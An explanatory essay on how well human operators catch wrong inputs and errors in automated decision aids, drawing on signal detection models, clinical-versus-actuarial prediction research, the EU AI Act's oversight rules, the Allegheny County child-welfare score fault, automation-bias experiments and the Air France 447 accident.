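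The formula for d′ is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve. Someone who recognises 84% of real hazards and raises a false alarm in 16% of safe cases has z-values of about 1 and −1, which gives a d′ of about 2.

*Systems with Human Monitors* treats the person and the automated monitor as two noisy channels whose noise is partly correlated. For two such judges, with sensitivities d₁ and d₂, the ideal combination has a sensitivity d′ given by

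d′² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judges' errors. It is 0 if knowing one judge's error doesn't help you predict the other's, and it approaches 1 as their errors match more closely. The formula assumes that the noise follows a normal curve with the same spread in safe and dangerous cases, and that both judges report how strong their evidence is.

Suppose the doctor's d′ is 2 and the program's is 1.5. If their errors are independent, the pair can reach 2.5, which would raise accuracy from 84% to 89% when hazards and safe cases are equally common. At ρ = 0.5 the pair can reach only 2.08. At ρ = 0.75 it reaches 2.0, the same as the doctor alone, and the best weight for the program's advice is zero. Above 0.75 the formula gives a small gain again, because an ideal judge could subtract some of the program's reading to cancel the shared noise, but a doctor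 is unlikely to do this in practice. A program that shows only red or green conveys less than a graded reading, and could bring this doctor to no more than about 2.3 even with independent errors.

Shared inputs raise ρ, the correlation between the two judges' errors. If three quarters of the variance in each judge's error comes from a sensor that both of them read, ρ is 0.75 and the weaker judge adds nothing. An operator who reads the same faulty sensor as the system therefore does not provide a second opinion. This can be hard to predict, because ρ may be low while the sensor works well and rise sharply when it fails.

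Elvers and ElRif (1997), in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, tested the effect of shared information. Their participants watched a system for abnormal states with an automated alarm while also doing a tracking task. The person and the alarm monitored the same, partly the same, or separate information. The more information they shared, the lower their combined sensitivity.

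### How far real operators fall short

People get much less from an aid than the formula allows, even when the aid's errors are independent of theirs. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) ran three experiments in which 113 people judged whether images of random dots were mainly blue or mainly orange. An aid with a d′ of 3 gave its answer first in half of the test trials. The participants knew that the aid was right 93% of the time, and they learned after every trial whether their own answer was right.

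Participants classified about 84% of the images correctly without the aid and about 90% with it. They would have scored 93% by copying all of the aid's answers. Their sensitivity (d′) rose by 0.54 with the aid, roughly a third of the possible gain.

The table compares their aided d′ with the d′ they would have reached by using each of seven strategies, pooled over the three experiments.

| Strategy | d′ compared with what participants achieved |
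|---|---|
| Weight both judges' evidence by their sensitivity (the ideal) | 1.00 higher |
| Give both judges' evidence equal weight | 0.92 higher |
| Use only the aid's choice of colour, and demand less evidence for that colour by the ideal amount | 0.69 higher |
| Answer "orange" unless both judges say "blue" | 0.46 higher |
| Always go with the more sensitive judge | 0.29 higher |
| Copy the aid at random in 93% of trials | 0.11 higher (possibly no difference) |
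| Toss a coin whenever the two disagree | 0.27 lower |

The result was close to what random copying would produce, but participants were probably not copying at random, because their answers leaned towards the aid's less than they would have under that strategy. Two other explanations fitted the data about equally well. Participants may have adjusted how much evidence they required, in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. Or each participant may have deferred to the aid in a fixed share of disagreements, with that share varying widely between people.

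If people adjust their demand for evidence too little, they override more often when their own evidence is strong, which is when an override is most likely to be right. If they instead give way in a fixed share of disagreements, the strength of their evidence doesn't affect how often they override. Bartlett and McCarley lean towards the first explanation, mainly because it seems unlikely that people would have no common tendency, but their data can't settle which is correct.

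In two of the three experiments, the aid also showed a number for the strength of its evidence. Participants could have followed the aid when the number was high and relied on their own judgment when it was low, but they did no better than those who saw only a colour. *No effect of cue format on automation dependence* found that likelihood ratios, confidence ratings and verbal expressions of confidence made little difference either.

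The shortfall seen with coloured dots also occurred in a simulated security check, according to *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*. In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues reanalysed five experiments in which people compared faces with the help of a recognition system. People with this help consistently did worse than the system did alone. However, McCarley (2020) reported in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* that pairs of people combined their judgements much more efficiently than people did with an aid.

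The benefit also depends on how accurate the person and the aid each are. In a further experiment in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley found that aids that were right 85% or 96% of the time improved performance, but an aid that was right 60% of the time did not. Even an ideal user with a d′ of 2 would have reached only 2.06 with the weak aid. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* compared novices with certified screeners, who detected far more. A diagnostic aid improved the novices' detection but not the screeners', but the difference between the two groups' gains narrowly missed statistical significance, so this is only weak evidence that experts benefit less.

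Aids can also slow people down. In two experiments reported in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), students sorted shapes with aids that were right 82% or 50% of the time. The researchers measured efficiency by comparing how quickly the students responded with and without an aid. Correct advice did not improve efficiency overall, while wrong advice reduced it for easy shapes in the first experiment and for all shapes in the second. The researchers excluded four of the 36 students from the first experiment's analysis because they were usually wrong on difficult shapes when the better aid was wrong. The researchers took this as a sign of disengagement, but these students could equally have been following the aid blindly, so the results may understate the harm from wrong advice.

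In all the dot experiments, the aid's evidence was independent of the participants' evidence, so their caution towards it was a mistake. The same caution could be useful at work, where a person and a system often rely on the same evidence.

### Counting the same evidence twice

People who treat overlapping evidence as independent count the shared part twice, a mistake known as correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models its effect on people who use AI recommendations. In the model, the benefit of a recommendation is the value of the new information it contains minus a penalty for using that information badly. If the penalty exceeds that value, the person does worse with the recommendation than without it.

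One of their medical examples shows how much independence matters. A disease affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and a program each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. A flag from either, considered by itself, puts the probability of disease at 6.5%. If both flag the patient and their evidence is independent, the probability is 83.1%. But if the program flags the patient solely because of the same laboratory value that alarmed the doctor, its agreement adds no evidence, and the probability is still 6.5%. A doctor who overlooks the shared source will mistakenly conclude that the patient probably has the disease.

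Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, extend the model to include how much weight a person gives the AI. They measure overlap as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. For the doctor with a d′ of 2 and the program with a d′ of 1.5, complete overlap means a ρ of 0.75. An ideal doctor would then ignore the program and stay at 2.0. In the extended model, a doctor who gives the program full weight, as if its evidence were new, falls to 1.91, which lowers accuracy by only about one percentage point. Giving the program full weight reduces accuracy only when the overlap exceeds 78%. At lower levels, the new information helps more than the double counting hurts.

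They conclude that when the person and the AI share much of their evidence, a somewhat more capable AI can make the person less accurate, because she has more evidence to count twice. They also conclude that distrust can help. If the same doctor gives the program half weight, her d′ falls only to 1.96. Training her to trust the program more would make her decisions worse unless she also learned which of its evidence she already had.

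Neither model covers false inputs, but double counting should do more harm with them. The mistyped 188 alarms the doctor, and the alert then appears to confirm her reading. This makes her less likely to suspect the number, which lowers h. Her own judgement is also worse because it relies on the same number, and this lowers m. Both changes make overriding less likely to improve her results.

There is only limited evidence that people double-count information they share with an AI. Kong and colleagues tested their model on data from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two language models from 2024. Across 2,199 pairs of answers, accuracy rose from 61% alone to 82% with AI. The workers gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight that an ideal user would, and the data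 ruled out the possibility that they completely ignored the overlap between their information and the AI's. But the estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for the smaller Llama-3.1-8b, so the workers had little shared information to double-count.

The workers' main error was overriding GPT-4o, the better model, too often. GPT-4o alone was right 88% of the time, compared with 85% for the workers it assisted. When it disagreed with a worker's first answer, the worker accepted its answer 70% of the time. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's stated confidence and the model's average accuracy on the question. The rule accepted GPT-4o's answer in 92% of disagreements and raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. But with Llama, the rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the workers. Kong and colleagues attribute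 this to the workers' ability to read the model's answer and judge its reasoning, which the rule could not do.

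## Three views on who should deal with unreliable inputs

The ChatBench workers lost accuracy by overriding the better language model too often, but with the weaker model they did better than a fixed rule. Earlier evidence in this field is also mixed, and people have based three different policies on it. The first is to follow the system except in rare cases where there is a clear reason not to. The second is to let the operator make the final decision, because she may have information that the system lacks. The third is to have designers and managers deal with bad inputs before a recommendation reaches the screen, so that safety doesn't depend on anyone's judgement in the moment.

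None of these policies was originally developed to deal with bad inputs, so applying any of them to a mistyped creatinine value takes an extra step of reasoning. The case for following the recommendation came from research on psychiatric patients and parolees, the case for trusting the operator from studies of fire commanders and nurses, and the case against relying on judgement in the moment from industrial control rooms.

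### Follow the system as a rule

Paul Meehl, a psychologist who also treated patients, set out this debate in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He compared two ways of turning the same facts about a person into a prediction. In clinical prediction, someone weighs the facts in their head. In statistical prediction, which later writers also call mechanical or actuarial, a formula or table combines them, so identical facts always produce identical predictions. The facts can come from any source, including human judgment. For example, a formula can use a psychiatrist's impression of a patient, recorded as a number, just as it can use a blood test result.

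Meehl found about 20 studies that compared formulas with clinicians' judgment. In every one the formula was at least as accurate, although many of the formulas were not the best that statisticians could have built. In a study Phyllis Wittman published in 1941, a rating scale was much better than the psychiatric staff at predicting how people with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock treatment. Many entries on the scale were vague impressions like those psychiatrists form every day. The scale did better despite these noisy inputs, presumably because noise hampered the psychiatrists too.

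*Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's part in the debate, credits him with making this a central question in applied psychology and with answering critics who thought the contest between the two methods was contrived.

In 1989, Dawes, Faust and Meehl reported in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* that formulas had equalled or beaten clinicians in virtually all of the nearly 100 comparisons made by then. They gave several reasons. A formula always gives the same result for the same facts, whereas a person's judgement varies with tiredness, recent experience and the order in which the facts arrive. People also often give weight to facts that predict nothing, while a formula can weight each fact by how well it has predicted the outcome before. And clinicians seldom find out how their predictions turned out, so they learn little from experience.

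Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled 136 studies of health and human behaviour in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000). Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, it was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, while clinical prediction was substantially better in 6% to 16%. The two were about equally accurate in the rest, and Meehl argued that the formula is preferable in those cases because it costs less. He attributed the few studies in which clinicians did better to chance and to clinicians having had more data than the formula. Extra data did not reliably help clinicians, though. Grove and colleagues found that they did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview.

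Most of these studies compare a person with a formula, but the doctor with a kidney alert sees the program's answer and can change it. Dawes, Faust and Meehl described an experiment closer to her situation, by Leli and Filskov (1984), in which clinicians used intelligence test results to identify patients with progressive brain damage. A statistical rule classified 83% of new cases correctly. Seeing the rule's results raised experienced clinicians' accuracy from 58% to 75% and inexperienced clinicians' from 63% to 68%, but both groups were wrong more often than right when they departed from the rule.

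Meehl allowed for exceptions, and his example of one has become the best-known part of his argument. A sociologist's formula gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. The sociologist then learns that the professor has just broken his leg. No sensible person would stick to the formula. It leaves out broken legs because they are so rare that the sample behind it probably contained none. But anyone can verify a broken leg, and it will almost certainly keep the professor from going.

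People may treat too many things as broken legs. If the sociologist also overrides the formula because it is raining or the professor seemed glum, he can easily lose more correct predictions than he gains from the real broken legs, just as the invented doctor lost accuracy when she wrongly suspected a fifth of the good inputs. Dawes, Faust and Meehl thought that clinicians do something like this when they are free to override. They suggested that clinicians might beat the formula by overriding it less often, but added that nobody had tested this properly. Meehl had already argued in his 1957 paper "When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?" that we should do so very seldom.

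Knowledge of a bad input can be a "broken leg" in Meehl's sense, a plain fact that the program lacks. If the laboratory technician calls to say that he typed 188 instead of 88, the doctor has such a fact and should act on it. If she merely finds the number surprising, she has something closer to a hunch. Even after the technician's call, the policy would have her correct the value and let the program recalculate.

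Another worry is that people abandon a good formula once they have seen it fail. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested this in *Algorithm Aversion*. Their participants made forecasts, for example of how well applicants to a business school would do there. They also chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Before choosing, some saw how the model had performed, some saw how the person had, and others saw both or neither. The model was more accurate than the people, but participants who had seen it perform, and therefore err, chose it less often, even when they had seen it beat the person. They lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a human forecaster who made similar mistakes.

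People are not always averse to algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore found in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) that people often gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Most of those participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, so both findings can be right. In another paper, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even very slightly. A designer could therefore keep overrides narrow without removing them.

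The evidence for following automated recommendations is large and consistent, but it comes mostly from one kind of situation. The fairest comparisons gave the person and the formula the same data, and tested the formula on cases much like those used to build it. Performing well despite the ordinary noise in hospital records does not protect a formula against a failed sensor. People who stop using a system after seeing it err may also be right to do so if the error came from an unrepaired fault. The participants in *Algorithm Aversion* had no such reason, because their model had made only the ordinary errors that every forecaster makes.

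### Leave the operator the last word

In *Sources of Power* (1998), Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how people decide under pressure, describes a fire lieutenant who led his crew into a house with a kitchen fire. They sprayed the fire with water, but it did not die down as it should have. The living room was hotter than a kitchen fire should have made it, and the fire was strangely quiet. The lieutenant ordered everyone out without knowing why, and soon afterwards the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in a basement he had not known about, and the floor had muffled the noise and held back some of the heat. The lieutenant credited extrasensory perception, but Klein thinks he had learned from years of fighting fires what a kitchen fire should be like.

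The people outside the house had a report of a kitchen fire. A computer working from that report would have recommended a sensible response to a kitchen fire, which would have been wrong because the report was wrong. The lieutenant could correct for this because he sensed the heat and sound directly. Supporters of this policy argue that some facts will always be missing from the record and that often only the person on the spot can supply them.

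Daniel Kahneman, who spent much of his career showing how intuition misleads people, was a natural opponent of this view. He and Klein spent several years trying to work out where they disagreed, and in 2009 published *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise: A Failure to Disagree*. They concluded that people can develop trustworthy intuitions if their surroundings contain valid cues, meaning signs that have a stable relationship with what will happen next, and if they can learn those cues through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

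Cues can be valid without making the outcome certain. Kahneman and Klein counted poker as a setting with valid cues because a good player can learn which bets are better, even though chance still decides single hands. By contrast, they thought the cues in picking individual shares and in long-range political forecasting were too weak for anyone to become skilled. They also compared the feedback available to anaesthetists, who see within moments how a patient reacts, with that available to radiologists, who may never hear whether a diagnosis was correct.

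In one of their examples, Beth Crandall, a colleague of Klein's, interviewed intensive care nurses for premature babies who had recognised that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test confirmed it. At first the nurses could not explain how they had known, but the interviews eventually produced a list of cues, some of which were missing from the nursing literature of the time. A nurse with this skill has grounds to question a reassuring laboratory result that does not fit the baby's condition.

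Kahneman and Klein agreed that people can feel sure of a judgement whether or not they have had the chance to learn the skill behind it, so an operator's certainty is not enough reason to accept an override. They also agreed that formulas tend to do better than people where cues are weak, because a formula uses weak cues consistently. This considerably narrows their disagreement with Meehl, because the clinicians he wrote about made long-range predictions and rarely learned the outcome, and so met neither condition for skilled judgement.

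The doctor with the kidney alert partly meets them. She has seen many patients with failing kidneys and soon learns whether a patient who looked well got worse. That experience may help her notice that the woman in the bed does not look like someone whose creatinine has more than doubled overnight, although early kidney failure often produces no visible signs. But she gets little practice at recognising typing errors, because hardly anyone tells her afterwards which numbers were wrong.

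The most famous override of a false warning took place on 26 September 1983, when Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. Shortly after midnight, the computers reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more, with the warning rated at the highest level of reliability. Petrov's job was to assess the warning and report to his superiors, who would have had only minutes to decide on a response. He told them it was a false alarm.

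He explained his reasons to David Hoffman of the *Washington Post* in *I Had a Funny Feeling in My Gut* (1999). His training had taught him to expect a massive first strike, so an attack with only five missiles made no sense to him. Ground radars showed nothing, although they could not yet have detected missiles beyond the horizon. He admitted that his decision was partly a guess. Investigators later found that a satellite had picked up sunlight reflected from cloud tops, and engineers rewrote the program that was supposed to filter out such signals.

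Petrov's case supports the argument from information better than the argument from expertise. No officer has had practice with real nuclear attacks, let alone quick feedback, so he could not have learned to recognise one by intuition. But he knew things about strategy that the satellite program did not use. Both sides in the debate can claim this knowledge as a broken leg, though a less certain one than Meehl's. A single success also does not show how often officers who dismiss warnings are right. Petrov was also one safeguard among several. Russia's mission to the United Nations argued in 2006 that no single officer could have started or prevented a nuclear war, because a decision to retaliate required confirmation from several independent sources.

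Lawmakers have turned the operator's last word into a legal duty. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, concerns high-risk systems, which include many that advise on welfare benefits, hiring or medical care. Providers, meaning the companies that develop such systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people in charge of oversight must be able to

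- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies and malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output, in any particular situation;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

The measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other bodily features, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control.

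The Act addresses bad inputs through system design and deployers' duties as well as human oversight. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, with back-up and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this. Under Article 26, deployers (the organisations that use the systems) must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and ensure that the input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as they control those data. But Article 14 does not specify how many wrong recommendations an overseer should catch, or how many right ones she may wrongly change.

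These duties do not yet apply. Most were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as those that assess benefit claims, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so it would not have covered a case like Petrov's.

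### Do not rest safety on judgement in the moment

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plant operators, published *Ironies of Automation* in 1983. The paper remains the starting point for people who doubt that a person can serve as the safeguard behind a machine. Bainbridge wrote that designers automate because they regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient, yet they leave the operator the tasks they do not know how to automate. Those tasks are usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

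Both jobs are harder than the work the machine took away. An operator who must take over needs skills that fade without use, so even an experienced operator may have lost them after years of watching a screen. The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran processes by hand would come in a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time, and something unusual is probably already happening.

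Watching is no easier. Research on vigilance has shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. If an automatic alarm does the watching, somebody still has to notice when the alarm stops working. Asking operators to write down readings at intervals does not solve the problem either, since people can copy numbers without taking in what they mean.

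Bainbridge argues that when a computer makes the decisions, "the human monitor has been given an impossible task". A company may install a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, faster and more precisely. The operator then cannot check in real time whether the computer has weighed them correctly, and can at best judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if the company introduced the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is hard to see why that same judgement should decide which of the computer's results to accept.

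Automatic control can also hide a fault until it is serious. When a pipe begins to leak slowly, a controller may keep the pressure steady by opening a valve a little further. The pressure gauge looks normal until the valve is fully open, so the operator discovers the leak only when the controller can no longer compensate for it. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. She also recommended regular practice, if possible by letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, and otherwise on simulators. The most successful systems may need the most spending on training because operators rarely have to step in.

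She criticized the careless division of work but did not propose removing people. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, goes further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight, including court decisions and early drafts of laws. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require that human involvement be meaningful. Green found that all three approaches assume people can judge an algorithm's output and correct its mistakes. After reviewing the experimental evidence, he concluded that people mostly cannot do this reliably. They follow bad advice and override good advice, and explanations and warnings have not dependably fixed either problem.

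In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing. The score must not be the deciding factor, and the judge must receive written warnings about its limits. The warnings give a judge reasons for caution but no way to find out whether a particular score is wrong.

Green also objects that such policies do harm even when nobody notices them failing. A promise of human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm, because the agency can say a person will catch the errors. If errors get through, the agency and the vendor can blame that person. Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use and present evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public would have to be able to review and reject the plan. Before relying on its doctors as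 a safeguard, a hospital that applied this to the kidney alert would enter some false creatinine values in a test system and count how many the doctors caught.

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) is about who takes the blame for an accident. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish, an anthropologist, argues that the human operator who last touched an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, even though she had only limited control over the system. This protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

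Two of Elish's cases began with bad inputs. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. This and other readings misled the operators, who cut back the emergency cooling the reactor needed. Early public accounts focused largely on operator error, while later analysis gave more weight to control room design and poor training.

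Thirty years later, ice blocked the airspeed probes on Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The computers received conflicting speeds and the autopilot disconnected, leaving a surprised crew to fly the aircraft by hand at night. The pilot at the controls raised the nose until the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. The stall warning also became misleading. It stopped when the measured speed was so low that the computers rejected it as invalid, and sounded again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. Elish accepts that the pilots made mistakes, but argues that years of automated flying had left them little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and that public discussion focused far more on the pilots than on this.

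Operators can be blamed even when they succeed. Petrov told Hoffman that investigators reproached him for not keeping his log up to date during the alarm, when he had a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other. McLaughlin and Spiess's model implies that fear of such treatment can also make an operator less useful as a safeguard.

Elish's cases are weaker evidence about operators' ability than about blame, because they are accidents and leave out the occasions when an operator corrected a bad reading without incident. Relying on designers to deal with bad inputs also has a difficulty that Bainbridge herself pointed out. Designers make mistakes too, and they can protect only against the bad inputs they foresee. The operator still has to deal with the rest, and will have had even less practice if the designers have dealt with everything else.

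### Five questions on which the views part

Supporters of all three policies would want the technician's meter connected to the record, and would want the doctor to act if the technician phoned to report his mistake. They disagree on five questions, mostly about facts.

The three views differ on whether operators can tell when the inputs are wrong. The case for giving operators the last word depends on their suspecting bad inputs much more often than good ones. Meehl's followers expect operators to see too many reasons to override the system, while Bainbridge expects them to miss the valid ones. Some of the best field evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff worked for a time with miscalculated risk scores.

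If the equipment can detect its own bad inputs, for example by comparing several sensors and rejecting the reading that disagrees with the others, the operator has less to catch and following the system becomes safer. If it cannot, Bainbridge's objections to human monitoring still apply, but designers have fewer alternatives to it.

A third question is whether it helps to show operators the quality of the inputs. Article 14 is based on the assumption that people oversee a system better when they understand its limits. Flagging doubtful data might help a doctor see which cases to question. It might also give her more reasons to override the program when it is right, or she might not read the flags on a busy ward.

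Another question is whether overrides do more good than harm. Leli and Filskov's clinicians did worse when they departed from the rule, but they had the same test results as the rule and no unusual facts that it had left out. Operators with independent information could do better, and the answer may differ between a hospital, a welfare office and a cockpit.

The last question is whether fixed rules or judgement works better when there are only seconds to act. In the 2002 collision over Überlingen, one crew followed its collision-avoidance equipment, while the other followed an air traffic controller whose instruction contradicted its equipment. A rule that crews must follow the equipment would have separated the aircraft if both had obeyed it, but it would also bind a crew whose equipment was using false data.

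## Can operators tell when the inputs are wrong?

The field evidence most favourable to operators comes from the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County. A software fault there fed false data into decisions about child abuse, which researchers could not ethically have done themselves. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the risk scores that hotline staff saw with the scores they should have seen.

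### A risk score with false zeros

Hotline staff take calls about suspected neglect or abuse and decide whether to screen each call in, which means sending a social worker to investigate, or to screen it out. The county holds hundreds of items of data on the people involved, such as earlier welfare cases and criminal records, and nobody can weigh them all consistently during a call. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that condenses these data into a score from 1 to 20. One statistical model predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home, and another predicts whether someone will call about the child again. The hotline worker sees the highest score that either model gives to any child in the call. If a child's removal score is 18 or more, the tool labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", but the worker can still screen it out with a supervisor's approval.

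The models worked as intended, but some of the database queries that supplied their inputs returned zero regardless of what the records contained. A family with several earlier welfare cases could therefore be scored as if it had none. Most displayed scores were still correct or close to it, but some were too low and others too high.

De-Arteaga and colleagues left out calls without a score, calls that the law requires the county to investigate, and calls about families already under investigation. For the remaining 11,802 they compared the displayed score with one recalculated from the corrected data. Workers had screened in 66% of the calls that the tool labelled mandatory, but 57% of those that carried the label by mistake. They therefore overrode 43% of the mistaken labels and 34% of all labels, a ratio of about 1.3, which is well short of the break-even ratio of 4.5 in the earlier invented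 example. (The 34% includes the mistaken labels, so the true ratio is somewhat higher.)

Workers did much better when the displayed score was too low. Among calls showing a score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those with an underestimated score, compared with about 30% of the others. Calls that should have carried the mandatory label were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score was displayed, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

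The workers did take the tool into account, since their choice of cases changed after it was introduced. They screened in 71% of the calls that deserved the mandatory label, up from 58% before. The share of all calls they screened in stayed at about 45%, probably because the county investigates as many cases as it has staff for.

### Did the workers notice the fault?

These results do not show that workers recognised false scores. Suppose two calls both show a score of 13. The first score is correct, but the second should be 18 because the fault turned that family's earlier welfare cases into zeros. A worker who opens both files will see those cases in the second one. If she gives some weight to both the score and the file, she will be more likely to send an investigator to the second family, even if she doesn't suspect that its score is wrong.

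The fault was also not random, because it replaced nonzero values with zeros and so could affect only people with something in their records. Families whose scores were underestimated therefore probably had more history on file than other families with the same displayed score, and workers could see that history.

Whether a worker corrects a score knowingly or by accident matters little for the children but a lot for the county, because a worker who doesn't suspect the score won't report it, and the fault will keep affecting other calls. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed the values behind each score, which implies that they didn't.

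The recalculated score is also an imperfect standard because it is a prediction, and a child with a score of 18 may be safe. De-Arteaga and colleagues partly addressed this by looking at what happened after an investigation. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers offered services to more than half of the families with underestimated scores and to 15% of the others. This suggests that the workers' extra investigations often reached families who needed help. It does not show how many of these families they missed, because outcomes are known only for investigated calls.

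Another problem is that records change as a case develops. For example, the county may later identify a different adult as the suspected abuser. An investigation could produce such a change and raise the recalculated score, so the worker's decision to investigate could influence the score used to judge that decision. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes affected scores less than the false zeros did, but they could not rerun the fault to separate the two effects.

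Workers mostly failed to correct scores that were too high. They were less likely to screen in calls with overestimated scores only when the displayed scores were in the highest range. One plausible reason is that workers can spot an underestimate from something in the file, such as an earlier case, but the only sign of an overestimate is that nothing in the file is alarming. Workers may also have thought it worse to miss an abused child than to send an investigator unnecessarily. The pattern may not hold elsewhere. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of sentencing in Maryland, where human errors had produced wrong recommendations. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly harsh, but were more likely to accept mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences.

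### Ignoring accurate instruments

Laboratory experiments on automation bias are much less encouraging. In the 1990s Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, studied this bias with Kathleen Mosier and NASA's Ames Research Center. *Automation*, her final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simplified version of a pilot's work. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and responded when gauges entered a red zone.

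Half of the students also had a monitoring aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave six instructions that contradicted the gauges or the map. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six false instructions. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none. The aid still improved overall performance, from about 84 correct responses per 100 events to about 89, because it was usually right.

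Excessive trust in the aid does not fully explain these errors. On average, the students thought it gave correct instructions 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. But students who thought it gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors, and those who felt they could leave responsibility to the aid made more.

A second experiment tested possible remedies with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Neither adding a second person nor displaying the word "verify" with each instruction reduced either kind of error. Telling students they must verify every instruction did not help measurably either. Teaching them about automation bias reduced the average number of false instructions they obeyed from 3.84 to 2.59, but did not reduce the number of events they missed. According to Skitka, a parallel study with professional pilots also found that automation bias persists in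 two-person crews.

The second student in each pair also had arithmetic problems to solve, and both students watched the same screen, so each could leave the checking to the other. The EU AI Act's rule that two people must separately confirm a biometric match might work better, because neither can assume the other has already checked.

Skitka's students had better evidence than the hotline workers, yet they corrected fewer errors. One likely reason is that checking was extra work for the students. A gauge stayed in the red zone for only ten seconds, and looking at it took attention away from steering. The hotline workers had to listen to the caller anyway, and many probably opened the file routinely. The students also faced no consequences for a mistake. Skitka's experiments show how often people neglect sound evidence under these conditions, but they do not test what happens when the evidence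 is false.

### Air France 447

The pilots of Air France Flight 447 had to deal with false readings on their instruments. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, reconstructs what the crew saw and did, in places to the second.

The Airbus A330's three airspeed probes began giving false readings at about 2:10:05. The autopilot and automatic engine control disconnected within seconds of each other, and the flight computers switched to a mode that no longer prevented the pilots from stalling the aircraft.

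The pilots' main displays include a *flight director*, a pair of crossbars that recommend how far to pitch or bank the aircraft to reach a selected target. During the next minute, the bars disappeared and returned several times without any action by the crew. Before the failure, their target had been to hold the cruising altitude. When the bars returned at 2:10:26, the target was to climb at 6,000 feet per minute, which later became 1,400, and the pilots never mentioned the change.

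The BEA considers it likely that the flight director bars influenced the pilot at the controls. They indicated a pitch of about 12.5 degrees nose-up while the aircraft was stalling, when he needed to lower the nose. The bars had disappeared and then returned, which may have made them more convincing, since a pilot could reasonably assume that the computers would show them again only if they were valid. By 2:10:46 two of the three speed measurements were valid again, but the bars still indicated a climb. Checking the speeds at that moment would not have exposed the whole problem, because the wrong target produced by the bad inputs was still in place.

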